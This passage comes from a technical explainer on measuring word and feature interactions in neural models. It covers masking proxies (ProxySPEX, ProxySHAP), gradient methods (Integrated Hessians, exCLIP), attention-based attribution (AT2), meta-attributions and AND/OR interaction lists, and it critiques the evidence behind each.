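The rate was consistently above 80 per cent in 20 samples from a film-review task and a captioning task. The researchers found these coefficients with SPEX, which doesn't assume hierarchy, so the test isn't circular. But the rate is a generous measure, because a list of single words plus the empty group would score 100 per cent without containing any interaction. On a stricter measure, which requires every subgroup to be on the list, the score fell somewhat as the list grew. Both models in the test, a DistilBERT classifier and CLIP, are small and don't generate text, so we don't know how hierarchical the interactions in a large language model are.

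### What ProxySPEX costs and how it fails

The budget is α·n·log₂(n) model calls, with α between 2 and 8 in the experiments. For n = 100 words, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 calls. In the paper's tests, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. Including the time to train the trees, it was about three times as fast as SPEX for the film reviews and five times as fast for CLIP.

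The rule is a rough guide from the theory of sparse signals, and it assumes that the number of important groups is proportional to n. At 1,000 words and α = 8, it gives about 80,000 calls, more than the 38,000 from the SPEX formula. The two formulas make different assumptions about long texts, so this comparison doesn't show that SPEX needs fewer calls for them.

ProxySPEX does badly when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random groups of five players, with no effects from smaller groups, and boosted trees fit it poorly. SPEX was designed for this kind of function, since ten coefficients rarely fall into the same bucket.

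We can check the trees by testing them on held-out masks. If they predict the model's outputs for these masks poorly, there is no reason to trust their interactions. A missing group of players is harder to notice. If no tree uses two players on the same path, the pair's score is exactly zero, and a reader could mistake this for evidence that the players don't interact.

### ProxySHAP: exact scores from the trees

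In May 2026, Thies and colleagues published ProxySHAP, which, like ProxySPEX, trains boosted trees on the model's outputs for masked inputs. ProxySHAP calculates the chosen interaction index directly from the leaves of the trees. ProxySPEX first computes Fourier coefficients from the trees, whose number can grow exponentially with tree depth, and then discards most of them.

Every leaf applies to masks in which certain players are visible and certain others are hidden. In the tree for "never fails", each leaf adds its value to the pair's score, and the sign flips once for each member that has to be hidden:

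| Never | Fails | Leaf value | Contribution to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0 | 0 |
| hidden | visible | −2 | +2 |
| visible | hidden | −1 | +1 |
| visible | visible | +2 | +2 |

The contributions add up to 5. When a path also contains other players, a closed formula gives the leaf's weight for the chosen index. The time per group grows only with the number of nodes in the trees. In most tests, the method was between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than using Fourier coefficients, although Fourier extraction could be slightly faster for triples in very shallow trees. The method covers ten indices, including the SII, k-SII, Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf indices.

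ProxySHAP also draws its masks differently, first picking the number of visible players, with every number equally likely, and then which players those are. Nearly empty and nearly complete inputs therefore appear far more often than if every mask were equally likely. This suits the SII, which gives equal weight to every number of other visible players.

### Correcting the proxy's errors

Exact scores for the trees aren't exact scores for the model. If the trees predict the outputs imperfectly, their interactions will be *biased*, and calculating them precisely doesn't help. ProxySHAP can correct for this because the indices are linear:

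interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the trees' errors

The last term is unknown, but SHAP-IQ can estimate it from the masks we already have. The correction reduces the noise in the earlier example, where one word added 10 to every output. Trees learn such an effect easily, so the remainder is close to zero, and so is the noise from multiplying it by random signs.

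However, the correction adds noise of its own, which grows quickly with group size. Thies and colleagues recommend it for inputs with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of calls is far above nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of players and k is the largest group size. For pairs among 100 players, nᵏ⁻¹ is only 100, but for inputs of medium length the correction helped only with more than 10,000 calls. For triples among 100 players, nᵏ⁻¹ is already 10,000.

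Their tests on 32 tabular datasets fit this pattern. For pairs under the SII, the correction helped with up to 90 players if the budget was large. For triples, it made the estimates worse with more than 30 players, even at large budgets. For Banzhaf pairs, it stopped helping at about 35 players, with 35,000 masks.

Comparing the scores with and without the correction needs no new model calls. If they are similar, the bias is probably small. If they differ widely, either the trees are biased or the correction is noisy. Repeating the estimate with new masks can show which, because the difference will change from run to run if the correction is noisy and stay about the same if the trees are biased.

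### How accurate ProxySHAP is

Thies and colleagues compared the methods on 54 data sets, explaining 30 predictions for most of them. They measured the squared error of the scores divided by the squared size of the true scores. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error at small and large budgets, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ was more accurate for pairs on some data sets with 33 to 36 features, when it was allowed enough model calls. A plain regression on pairs also had the lowest error in some cases, but it became impractical for longer inputs and larger groups.

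These results are weaker evidence about language models than the number of data sets suggests. Of the 54 data sets, 46 are tabular and only one contains text. That one consists of film reviews with 14 tokens, short enough for exact computation. For every table with more than 25 features, the model to be explained was a set of boosted trees, which favors a tree-based proxy. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that ProxySHAP also did well on neural networks and artificial functions. It also beat ProxySPEX in their tests on CLIP, with 60 to 72 players.

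The comparison with ProxySPEX has two further limits. It used default tree settings for both methods, whereas Butler and colleagues tune the trees for each input. It also measured the accuracy of the index, which ProxySPEX's pruning isn't designed to preserve. Dropping hundreds of tiny Fourier coefficients hardly affects the predicted outputs, but a pair's Shapley interaction sums the coefficients of many larger groups, so the omissions can add up. When Thies and colleagues let ProxySPEX keep more coefficients, its scores moved closer to ProxySHAP's.

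The default is 100 trees of depth 6, but for long inputs with more than 1,000 features, 2,000 trees of depth 3 with a slower learning rate were clearly better at every budget tested. Trees this shallow can't represent an interaction among four features, because each path splits on at most three. Deeper trees became useful only as the number of masks grew.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on the number of players and model calls. The boundaries in the table are approximate, and the evidence for long texts comes from few models.

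| Players | Calls available | Method | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 14 | 2ⁿ, at most 16,384 | Exact computation | Nothing from sampling |
| 15 to 30 | A few thousand | ProxySHAP with the correction for pairs | Noisy corrections for triples |
| About 30 to 40, pairs only | Many times the number of pairs | KernelSHAP-IQ, compared with ProxySHAP | Unstable scores if calls are too few |
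| 30 to 1,000 | 2 to 8 times n·log₂(n) | ProxySHAP without the correction for index scores, ProxySPEX for a short formula | Missed groups without a hierarchy |
| 100 to 1,000 | 25,000 to 40,000, in parallel | SPEX | Too many large coefficients |
| Any | Less than n·log₂(n) | Larger units, a linear surrogate or four-call tests of chosen pairs | Unexpected interactions stay hidden |

When each model call is slow, a method's running time depends mostly on the number of calls, and differences in the time needed to fit trees or extract scores matter much less. At 100 milliseconds per call and without parallel runs, 5,000 calls take a little over 8 minutes, and the 25,500 calls for SPEX take about 42 minutes.

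For a long text, it makes sense to start by running the model on random masks and saving the outputs. A linear surrogate, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP can all use these outputs, so comparing them on held-back masks requires no further model calls. If the trees fitted by ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP predict much better than the linear surrogate, their strongest groups are worth examining. If both the trees and the linear surrogate predict badly, rerunning the model on some masks shows how noisy its outputs are, and training on half of the masks shows whether more data would help. If neither noise nor a lack of data explains the poor fit, SPEX is worth the additional model calls, because it can find a small number of large groups even when their subgroups have no effect.

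## Methods that use gradients and attention

The methods in the previous section need only the model's outputs, but anyone with the model's weights can also use its gradients and attention weights. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when each input number changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all tokens. Attention weights take even less computation, because the model already calculates them. Either could replace running the model on many masked inputs, but a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a token's vector, whereas masking removes the whole token.

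### Integrated Gradients, applied twice

Integrated Gradients, a single-score method from 2017, bridges this gap by adding up many small changes. It starts from a *baseline* x′, an input that stands for missing information, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. The score of feature i is

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α is the fraction of the path covered. In practice, we average the gradient over a number of points on the line and multiply by the distance. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). There is nothing halfway between two words, so for text the path runs through the tokens' vectors.

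Janizek and colleagues noticed that each score is itself a smooth function of the input. We can therefore apply Integrated Gradients to φᵢ and find out how much feature j contributes to feature i's score. Differentiating φᵢ with respect to xⱼ turns the first derivative of f into a second derivative. It also adds a factor of α, because shifting xⱼ shifts a point at fraction α of the path by only α times as much. The second application has its own path, with fraction β, and the result for two different features is

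Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

The method is called *Integrated Hessians*, after the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The second derivative in this formula measures how the effect of one feature changes as the other changes, so it is the smooth counterpart of the discrete derivative. A feature's entry with itself, Γᵢᵢ, has an extra first-derivative term and equals the feature's score minus its interactions with all other features. All the entries add up to f(x) − f(x′).

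The second derivative at the input alone can miss strong interactions, though using it would be simpler. In the earlier network whose output is high only when exactly one of two features is on, the output is flat around every real input, so the second derivatives there are zero. The interaction shows up only along the path.

### A worked example: f(x, y) = xy

Take x = 2, y = 3 and a baseline of zero, so the output rises from 0 to 6. At fraction α of the path, the slope in the x direction is 3α, which averages 1.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 3, and the same calculation gives y a score of 3. In general, each score is xy/2. Applying the method to xy/2 divides it in half again:

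| | Contribution of x | Contribution of y |
|---|---|---|
| Score of x | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score of y | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The four entries add up to 6, as they should. But neither feature changes the output while the other is zero, so the whole output is an interaction (6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6). The two entries for the pair contain only half of it, and the other half appears as separate effects of x and y. In their 2026 paper on meta-attributions, Baniecki and colleagues call this leakage and trace it to the path, which moves both features away from the baseline at the same time.

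The result also depends on the baseline. If we start from x = 1 and y = 1, each of the pair's entries falls from 1.5 to 0.5. If the baseline already has y = 3, y never changes and the interaction is zero, just as filling a black patch with black changes nothing. When no single baseline is natural, Janizek and colleagues suggest averaging over many from the training data, a variant they call Expected Hessians. Even with this averaging, most points on the path blend a baseline with real words, a mixture absent from the training data.

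Integrated Hessians also needs a smooth network. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which consists of two straight lines. The second derivatives of these networks are zero wherever they exist, so the method finds no interactions. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, log(1 + exp(cx))/c, which rounds off the corner and approaches ReLU as c grows. The replacement requires no retraining, and a smoother function needs fewer points on the path, but the scores then apply to a slightly different network. BERT and DistilBERT use GELU, which is already smooth.

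### What Integrated Hessians found in DistilBERT

The best-known results come from a DistilBERT model that Janizek and colleagues trained on film reviews in 2020. Besides the "painfully funny" example from earlier, they looked at a sentence that used several negative adjectives to describe one film. The word "movie" interacted negatively with each adjective, and the adjectives interacted positively with one another.

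Positive interactions between negative words are a sign of saturation. Suppose either of two negative adjectives lowers the score by 3 on its own, and the two together also lower it by 3. Their interaction is then −3 + 3 + 3 = +3. The two documents with the same date in the earlier example had an interaction of −3 because each raised the score. Redundancy gives an interaction opposite in sign to the individual effects, so a positive pair score alone doesn't show whether two words reinforce each other.

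These examples use a few chosen sentences and one small model, so they illustrate what the method can show more than how accurate it is. The simulated tests are better evidence of accuracy. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on ten features with 20 known pairwise interactions, then removed the pairs that each method ranked highest and retrained. Integrated Hessians identified the important pairs faster than most other methods. According to the paper's text, it outperformed all of them, but according to a figure caption, it outperformed all except sampled Shapley interactions, which took far more computation. With 500 features, computing the sampled interactions for 1,000 inputs would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours.

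### Models that compare two inputs

Some models turn two inputs into vectors separately and then compare the vectors. CLIP does this for a picture and a caption, and sentence transformers do it for two texts. The output is a dot product,

f(a, b) = g(a) · h(b)

where g and h are the two encoders. A heat map over the caption can't show which part of the picture each word matched.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, developed a pairwise method for sentence transformers. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, extended it to pictures and captions, and other researchers often call this version exCLIP or XCLIP. It starts from a difference of four outputs, like the one for "never fails":

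f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, s) + f(r, s)

Here r is a black picture and s is a row of padding tokens. This difference equals the sum of all *cross-derivatives*, added up as the picture changes from r to a and the caption changes independently from s to b. A cross-derivative measures how the effect of a small change in one patch depends on a word in the caption. Because neither encoder depends on the other's input, each cross-derivative is the first derivative of g times the first derivative of h, summed over the numbers in the embedding. The method therefore needs no second derivatives and also works with ReLU.

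Integrated Gradients, applied to each number in the embedding, gives every image patch and every word a vector. The score of a patch and a word is the dot product of their vectors. Suppose a patch with a dog has the vector (2, 0), a patch with grass has (0, 1), and the word "dog" has (1.5, −0.5). "Dog" then scores 3 with the dog patch and −0.5 with the grass patch.

The function xy is the simplest model of this kind, with g(x) = x and h(y) = y. The method assigns the full 6 to the pair because it varies x and y independently, while Integrated Hessians varies them together and splits the 6 into four parts.

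The scores add up to the four-output difference, which is not the same as the similarity that the model reports. Moeller and colleagues assume that the three terms with a black picture or an empty caption are close to zero and drop them. If they aren't, part of the similarity is missing. With invented values of 0.30 for the real pair, 0.12 for the black picture with the caption, 0.10 for the picture with padding and 0.08 for both references, the scores add up to

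0.30 − 0.12 − 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.16

The remaining 0.14 is unrelated to matching this picture to this caption, and it is not assigned to any patch or word. Pairs within one input have no scores either. If "hot" and "dog" mean something different together, the effect is spread over each word's scores with the patches. FIxLIP, the masking method that Baniecki and colleagues published in 2025, scores single players and all pairs, including pairs within one input. A player's own score plus p times the sum of its pair scores equals its average effect under p-weighted masks.

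For sentence transformers, Möller and colleagues made the three reference terms exactly zero by subtracting the reference's embedding from every embedding and using a plain dot product instead of cosine similarity. This requires fine-tuning. Their best adjusted model scored 85.9 on a standard similarity test, compared with 87.6 for the ordinary version. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), the approximate scores for unmodified models correlate well enough with the exact ones.

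The number of path points needed depends heavily on the layer. In one sentence transformer, 50 points gave an error of about 0.005 at the ninth layer, but the seventh needed 1,000 points, and earlier layers had not converged after 2,500. Moeller and colleagues therefore explain CLIP from the second-to-last hidden layer, again with 50 points. By that layer, attention has mixed information between positions many times, so a high score for a patch's position may partly reflect what the neighbouring patches show.

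A short list of the top token pairs can also be misleading. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the top 5 per cent of token pairs added up to 77 per cent of the similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. The standard deviation fell below 5 points only when at least 78 per cent of token pairs were included.

### Do attention weights show interactions?

Attention weights don't reliably measure interactions between tokens, even though an attention layer computes a weight for every pair. The weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish reinforcement from redundancy. They are also the same whether we explain the score for "positive" or for "negative".

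In the earlier one-layer example with equal attention, every pair of tokens has an attention weight of 1/n, but no pair interacts when a mask token replaces hidden words. Two words can also interact without any attention between them. For example, BERT's classification token can attend to "never" and "fails" separately, and a later fully connected layer can combine them.

In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) calculated exact Shapley interaction values by masking tokens and correlated them with the attention weights in each layer and head. The correlations were weak and inconsistent. The gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights correlated more strongly with the interaction values, and in more layers and heads.

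This result fits the arguments above, but the evidence is limited. Eggen and colleagues call it a preliminary analysis of selected sentences, and they don't report the number of sentences or any correlation coefficients. The analysis doesn't show how weak the relationship is, or whether it holds beyond the BERT classifiers in the rest of their study.

Their main experiment used proper samples, but it tested scores for single tokens. They compared several token rankings with a deletion test like the one for SLALOM, in which a larger fall in the output means a better ranking.

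| Ranking based on | Short film reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.074 | 0.039 |
| Attention between all pairs of tokens | 0.102 | 0.106 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.132 | 0.133 |
| Attention between all pairs, times gradient | 0.176 | 0.125 |
| Attention from the classification token, times gradient | 0.209 | 0.236 |
| SHAP | 0.216 | 0.178 |

Gradients helped in every case, though only slightly for all pairs on IMDb. The weights between ordinary tokens, which look most like interactions, were less useful than the weights from the classification token alone. The gradient versions set negative gradients to zero, so they leave out any attention that lowers the output.

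### AT2: learning which attention heads to trust

Averaging attention over all heads works for some language models and fails badly for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suspected that only some heads show which text the model is using. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for every head. The score of a source, such as a sentence or a token, is

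score = Σ θₕ × (attention from the answer to the source in head h)

where the sum runs over the heads in all layers, 1,024 of them in Llama-3.1-8B.

AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 training examples. It runs each example 32 times, each time hiding a random subset of the sources, half of them on average. It then chooses the coefficients that make the total score of the visible sources correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the original answer. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if AT2 has to recompute the attention weights.

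In tests on three models with up to 8 billion parameters, AT2 predicted the effects of hiding sources about as well as a linear surrogate fitted separately to each example with many masked inputs. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention performed poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. Training AT2 takes as much computation as fitting surrogates to 250 examples with 256 masked inputs each.

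AT2 shows that attention contains useful information about influence, but it doesn't measure interactions. It adds up one score per source and uses only the attention from the answer to each source, not the attention between sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to remove irrelevant passages accompanying questions that need two passages to answer, which improved the answers. But as with Ada's two sentences, the scores can't show that each passage is useless without the other. The size of a score is also hard to interpret, because doubling all the coefficients would leave the correlation unchanged.

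### Effects that run in one direction

Pair scores are normally symmetric, so "never" and "fails" have the same interaction score in either order. *Meta-attributions*, which Baniecki and colleagues introduced in 2026, measure how much token j changes the *score* of token i, which can differ from how much token i changes the score of token j.

The meta-attribution from token j to token i measures how much j contributes to i's attribution score, which can come from any method that gives each token a single score. The calculation keeps i visible, masks different subsets of the other tokens, and records i's score each time. These scores define a new value function whose players are the other tokens, and the meta-attribution is j's Shapley value in it. Token i's own effect is its score when all the other tokens are masked. This effect and the contributions from the other tokens add up to i's original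 score.

In the two-word input "never fails", the Shapley value of "never" is −1 when "fails" is hidden and +1.5 when it is visible, so "fails" contributes +2.5 to it. "Never" also contributes +2.5 to the Shapley value of "fails", which rises from −2 to +0.5 when "never" is visible. The two contributions add up to 5, the interaction we calculated at the start. Baniecki and colleagues proved that, with Shapley values, the two contributions always add up to the Shapley–Taylor score at order 2. The contributions are also always equal, so they can't be used to tell which word affects the other more.

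Other scoring methods give different values for the two directions. The paper's example is f(x, y) = x + xy². At x = 1 and y = 3, the output is 10. Relative to a baseline of zero, x alone contributes 1 and the interaction contributes 9.

| Method | x alone | y alone | From y to x | From x to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta-attributions of Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
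| Meta-attributions of Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Meta-attributions of gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 9 | 18 |

Integrated Hessians gives y a separate effect of 4, although y does nothing when x is zero. The meta-attributions avoid this leakage. However, for the same function, the scores in the two directions are equal under Shapley values and unequal under the two gradient methods. The direction therefore depends on the scoring method and doesn't show that one token causes the model to process another differently.

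Meta-attributions can still help us understand a confusing heat map. In the small arithmetic transformer mentioned earlier, AttnLRP, a version of LRP for attention layers, assigned opposite-signed scores to a minus sign and the number −5 that followed it. The meta-attributions showed that the minus sign contributed 5.38 to the score of −5, while −5 contributed −1.95 to the score of the minus sign. Subtracting −5 raises the result, so the minus sign's positive contribution makes sense.

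For the language model Gemma 3, Baniecki and colleagues averaged scores over up to 100 generated tokens. In a medical prompt, "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", while "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". They also counted how many of the pairs marked by people were among the strongest pairs, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness. They describe the language-model results as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts and say that a proper comparison would need tests such as removing the top pairs. The evidence for image–text models is stronger; a later section covers it and exCLIP's test scores.

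### Access and cost

| Method | What it needs | What gets a score | Cost for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking methods | Outputs only | Single players and groups | Often thousands of model calls |
| Integrated Hessians | Weights and a smooth network | Pairs | Second derivatives at about 50 to 300 path points |
| exCLIP and its text version | Gradients of two separate encoders | Pairs across the two inputs | About 50 path points for a late layer, sometimes over 2,500 for early ones |
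| Attention times gradient | Attention weights and gradients | Single tokens | One forward and one backward pass |
| AT2 | Attention weights, and masked inputs for training | Single sources | Less than half a forward pass, after about 64,000 for training |
| Meta-attributions | Masked inputs and whatever the scoring method needs | Pairs with a direction | One run of the scoring method per mask, up to 2ⁿ masks |

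Someone who can reach a model only through a company's interface usually can't get its gradients or attention weights, but can still use the masking methods. They could also compute meta-attributions of Shapley values, but these are only the Shapley–Taylor scores split in half.

Access to a model's weights doesn't always reduce the computation needed to score pairs of words. In a straightforward version of Integrated Hessians, one second-derivative pass gives a word's interactions with all other words at one path point. A text of 100 words with 50 path points takes 5,000 passes, each requiring more computation than a model call. ProxySPEX needs about 1,300 to 5,300 ordinary model calls for the same text and can also find interactions among more than two words. Gradients save the most computation when a model has two separate encoders and a late layer is informative enough.

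A gradient method and a masking method can also give different results for a pair of words because they measure different changes. The four-call test measures how the model's output changes when the words are actually hidden.

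## Describing a language model by a short list of AND and OR interactions

The interactions in the previous sections measure how a model's output responds to masking. Researchers in and around Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University make a stronger claim, that a small number of interactions are the patterns a network uses to reach its output. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) describes these interactions as concepts, and as causal patterns in a sparse graph that explains the network. If this claim is right, we could read a model's reasoning from a list of word groups with a number for each.

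### Two kinds of interaction

An *AND interaction* adds its effect to the output only when every player in the group is visible. An *OR interaction* adds its effect when at least one of them is visible. The table shows both for a pair, with an effect of 3:

| Visible players | AND interaction | OR interaction |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only the first | 0 | 3 |
| only the second | 0 | 3 |
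| both | 3 | 3 |

The AND column matches Ada's two sentences, which raise the answer's score only when both are present. The OR column matches the two documents with the same date, either of which is enough on its own.

If a list contains only AND interactions, their effects are the Möbius coefficients, and redundant evidence takes many terms. The two documents need three terms, +3 for each document and −3 for the pair. Ten documents with the same date would need 1,023 terms, each +3 or −3, while one OR interaction covers all ten documents. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the similar example of a network that recognises the sky from any one of many blue patches.

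### Splitting the output

To use both kinds of interaction, the researchers divide the output for every masked input into two parts:

AND part = v(S)/2 + γ(S)

OR part = v(S)/2 − γ(S)

Each mask has one free number, γ(S). Once these numbers are fixed, the AND effects are the Möbius coefficients of the AND part. The OR effects come from the same formula applied to the OR part, with visible and hidden swapped and the sign reversed. An optimiser adjusts the γ values to minimise the sum of the absolute effects, which pushes most effects towards zero, as in LASSO. The researchers then keep the effects above a threshold.

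Noise grows with group size, so Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, also let the optimiser shift each output by up to 1 per cent of the difference between the model's outputs for the complete and the fully masked input. With ten words as players, each prompt takes 1,024 model calls, and the optimisation adds 30 to 60 seconds.

The smallest sum doesn't always single out one list. The outputs for "never fails" in the earlier example were 0, −1, −2 and +2, and all three of these lists reproduce them exactly:

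| List | never | fails | never AND fails | never OR fails | Sum of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | −1 | −2 | +5 | – | 8 |
| Split A | 0 | −1 | +4 | −1 | 6 |
| Split B | +1 | 0 | +3 | −2 | 6 |

Splits A and B both reach the minimum of 6, as does any mixture of the two, but "never" has no effect of its own in split A and a positive effect in split B. The model's outputs are the same in both cases, so the split the optimiser finds would depend on details such as its starting values.

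### What the algebra guarantees

The full list of interactions reproduces the model's output for every masked input, a property called *universal matching*. This property holds for any set of numbers. If we replaced a model's 1,024 outputs with random numbers, the full list computed from them would reproduce them just as exactly. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats universal matching as a theoretical guarantee that the interactions are faithful to the model.

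The claim that a few interactions are enough is empirical and could be false. Ren and colleagues point out that random noise in the outputs would give most interactions a nonzero effect. Qin and colleagues found that the largest 3 or 5 per cent of interactions matched a language model's outputs on all masked inputs, with an error they call minimal.

Even the top 3 per cent of interactions can be too many to read. Their example question has 13 words as players, which gives 8,192 masked inputs and 16,384 possible AND and OR interactions, so the top 3 to 5 per cent would be about 490 to 820 interactions. Lou and colleagues give a more manageable range of 50 to 150 per prompt, with ten words as players.

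The close match also shows that the interactions compress the model's outputs, but not that they can predict new ones. The method uses the outputs for all the masks to choose the interactions, so no masks of the same words are left to test them on.

### The sparsity theorem

Ren and colleagues proved that a network can have only a limited number of large AND interactions under three conditions:

- **Bounded order.** No group of more than M players has an interaction, where M is smaller than the number of players n.
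- **A steady rise.** The average output over all masks with m visible players never falls as m grows.
- **No collapse under masking.** Going from m visible players to a smaller number m′ leaves at least (m′/m)ᵖ of the average output, measured from the fully masked input. If half the players disappear, at least 50 per cent must remain for p = 1, or 35 per cent for p = 1.5.

The proof first bounds the sum of all interactions of a given order. This sum grows roughly like nᵖ, with a correction to the exponent that depends on the interactions themselves. Bounding the total size of the effects then restricts how many can be large. If their absolute values add up to 10, for example, at most 20 can reach 0.5.

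The result is weaker when positive and negative effects cancel, because the first step limits only their net sum. A net sum of 1 could consist of +5.5 and −4.5, which allows ten times as many large interactions as a sum of 1 with no negative effects.

Ren and colleagues tested whether three language models meet the conditions, using 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and treating ten words in each sentence as players. They counted an interaction as large if it reached 5 per cent of the largest. The last two columns show average counts out of 1,024 possible interactions.

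| Model | Sentences with a steady rise | Large interactions | Upper bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 184 |

The exponent p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. For the first condition, the researchers set M = 9, which excludes only the group of all ten players. They showed separately that interactions among many words were usually close to zero.

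The conditions are sufficient for a short list but not necessary. In sentences without a steady rise, the models still had only 43 to 80 large interactions on average. The average output for "Never fails" falls from 0 to −1.5 and then rises to +2, which breaks the second condition, yet three terms describe it completely. Tasks that depend on every input are more likely to lack a short list, such as the researchers' example of deciding whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s.

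This is decent evidence of sparsity for short lists of words in small models from 2022 and 2023. The theorem covers only AND interactions, but Qin and colleagues extend it to OR interactions by treating an OR as an AND with visible and hidden words swapped. The theorem's conditions would then have to hold for each part of the split output, but Ren and colleagues tested them on the whole output.

### Three studies from 2026

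Researchers have since used these lists to study fine-tuning, compare models and measure the effect of prompt formatting. Zhang's group did the first two studies. Wen Shen, the corresponding author of the third, also co-authored the sparsity theorem.

**Fine-tuning.** In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked interactions in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on prompts paired with the desired responses. The data were legal questions, general instructions and comments labelled with emotions. The players were words sampled from each prompt, but the researchers don't state exactly how many. They checked sparsity on 20 inputs per setting and don't state how many inputs they used in the main analysis.

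Most of the interactions that disappeared did so within about 1,000 training steps. They typically involved many words, their positive and negative effects cancelled out, and almost none appeared in a second model fine-tuned on the same data. The interactions that survived involved fewer words, and in most cases more than half of them, weighted by size, also appeared in the second model. Later training added many new interactions among large groups of words, while the gap between training and test loss grew.

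Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, that this stage is "extremely brief", and that collecting large fine-tuning datasets may have limited value. Their training settings suggest a less surprising explanation. At 64 examples per step, 1,000 steps used 64,000 examples, more than the roughly 58,000 comments in the emotion dataset. The brief stage therefore lasted at least one full pass through the dataset, out of 30 in total. We would expect some overfitting in the later passes, and the result doesn't show that a smaller dataset would have been enough.

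**Shared interactions.** Lou and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 16 open models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. They used 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, with ten randomly chosen content words as players. For each pair, they explained a next token that both models ranked highly. They counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in both models with the same sign.

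Each prediction had only 2 to 22 shared interactions, compared with 58 to 78 that were not shared. The shared ones still accounted for 61 to 77 per cent of the prediction score among the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that advanced models converge on common patterns.

These percentages are based on net effects, so two models can have a high percentage even when their lists are mostly different. Suppose the shared interactions add up to +3, and the others are +10 and −9. The others have a net effect of +1, so the shared interactions account for 3/(3 + 1) = 75 per cent of the score, although the absolute effects of the others add up to 19.

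Qin and colleagues tested how prompt formatting affects interactions in 50 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions from two standard benchmarks, ARC and MMLU. The players were the words of the question and its answer options. Each question appeared in five formats that differed only in details such as "Answer:" versus "ANSWER:". They counted an interaction as unstable if its sign changed, or if its size more than doubled or fell by more than half.

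In the case studies, 60 to 80 per cent of the large interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Interactions were more stable in larger models, in instruction-tuned models and in prompts with worked examples. Most of this improvement came from small groups of words.

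Qin and colleagues interpret the changes as hidden instability in the model's reasoning, but the method could also cause some of them. The optimiser may settle on a different split, as in the "never fails" table. Noise is another possible cause, and it affects large groups most.

Large groups could therefore look unstable even if the model's reasoning hadn't changed. The same problem affects the other two studies, where interactions among many words also tended to be specific to one model and to cancel each other out. A simple control would be to add small random changes to the outputs for one format and extract the interactions again. The share of interactions that changed would show how much instability comes from the method.

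### Does the model compute this way?

Members of the programme have themselves raised doubts about the strong claim. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) acknowledge that "there still lacks a solid guarantee" that interactions represent meaningful concepts. To address this, they ran experiments in which trained networks usually had few large interactions, which recurred across inputs and helped to distinguish categories. Ren and colleagues write that it is "still hard to say" that interactions are the ultimate explanation of a network. The open problems they list include using interactions to distinguish memorisation from logical reasoning.

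Recurrence across inputs is relevant evidence, because a concept that a network really uses should appear more than once. Ren and colleagues also argue that recurrence follows from sparsity, since the total number of patterns would otherwise grow enormously. That argument is weak, because a limit of 50 interactions per input doesn't limit how many different ones appear across a million inputs.

We can infer little about the computation inside a network from sparsity alone. Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task, not to the architecture or to sparse parameters. A network that handles masked inputs smoothly will usually have a short list, and networks that work very differently inside could all handle masked inputs smoothly.

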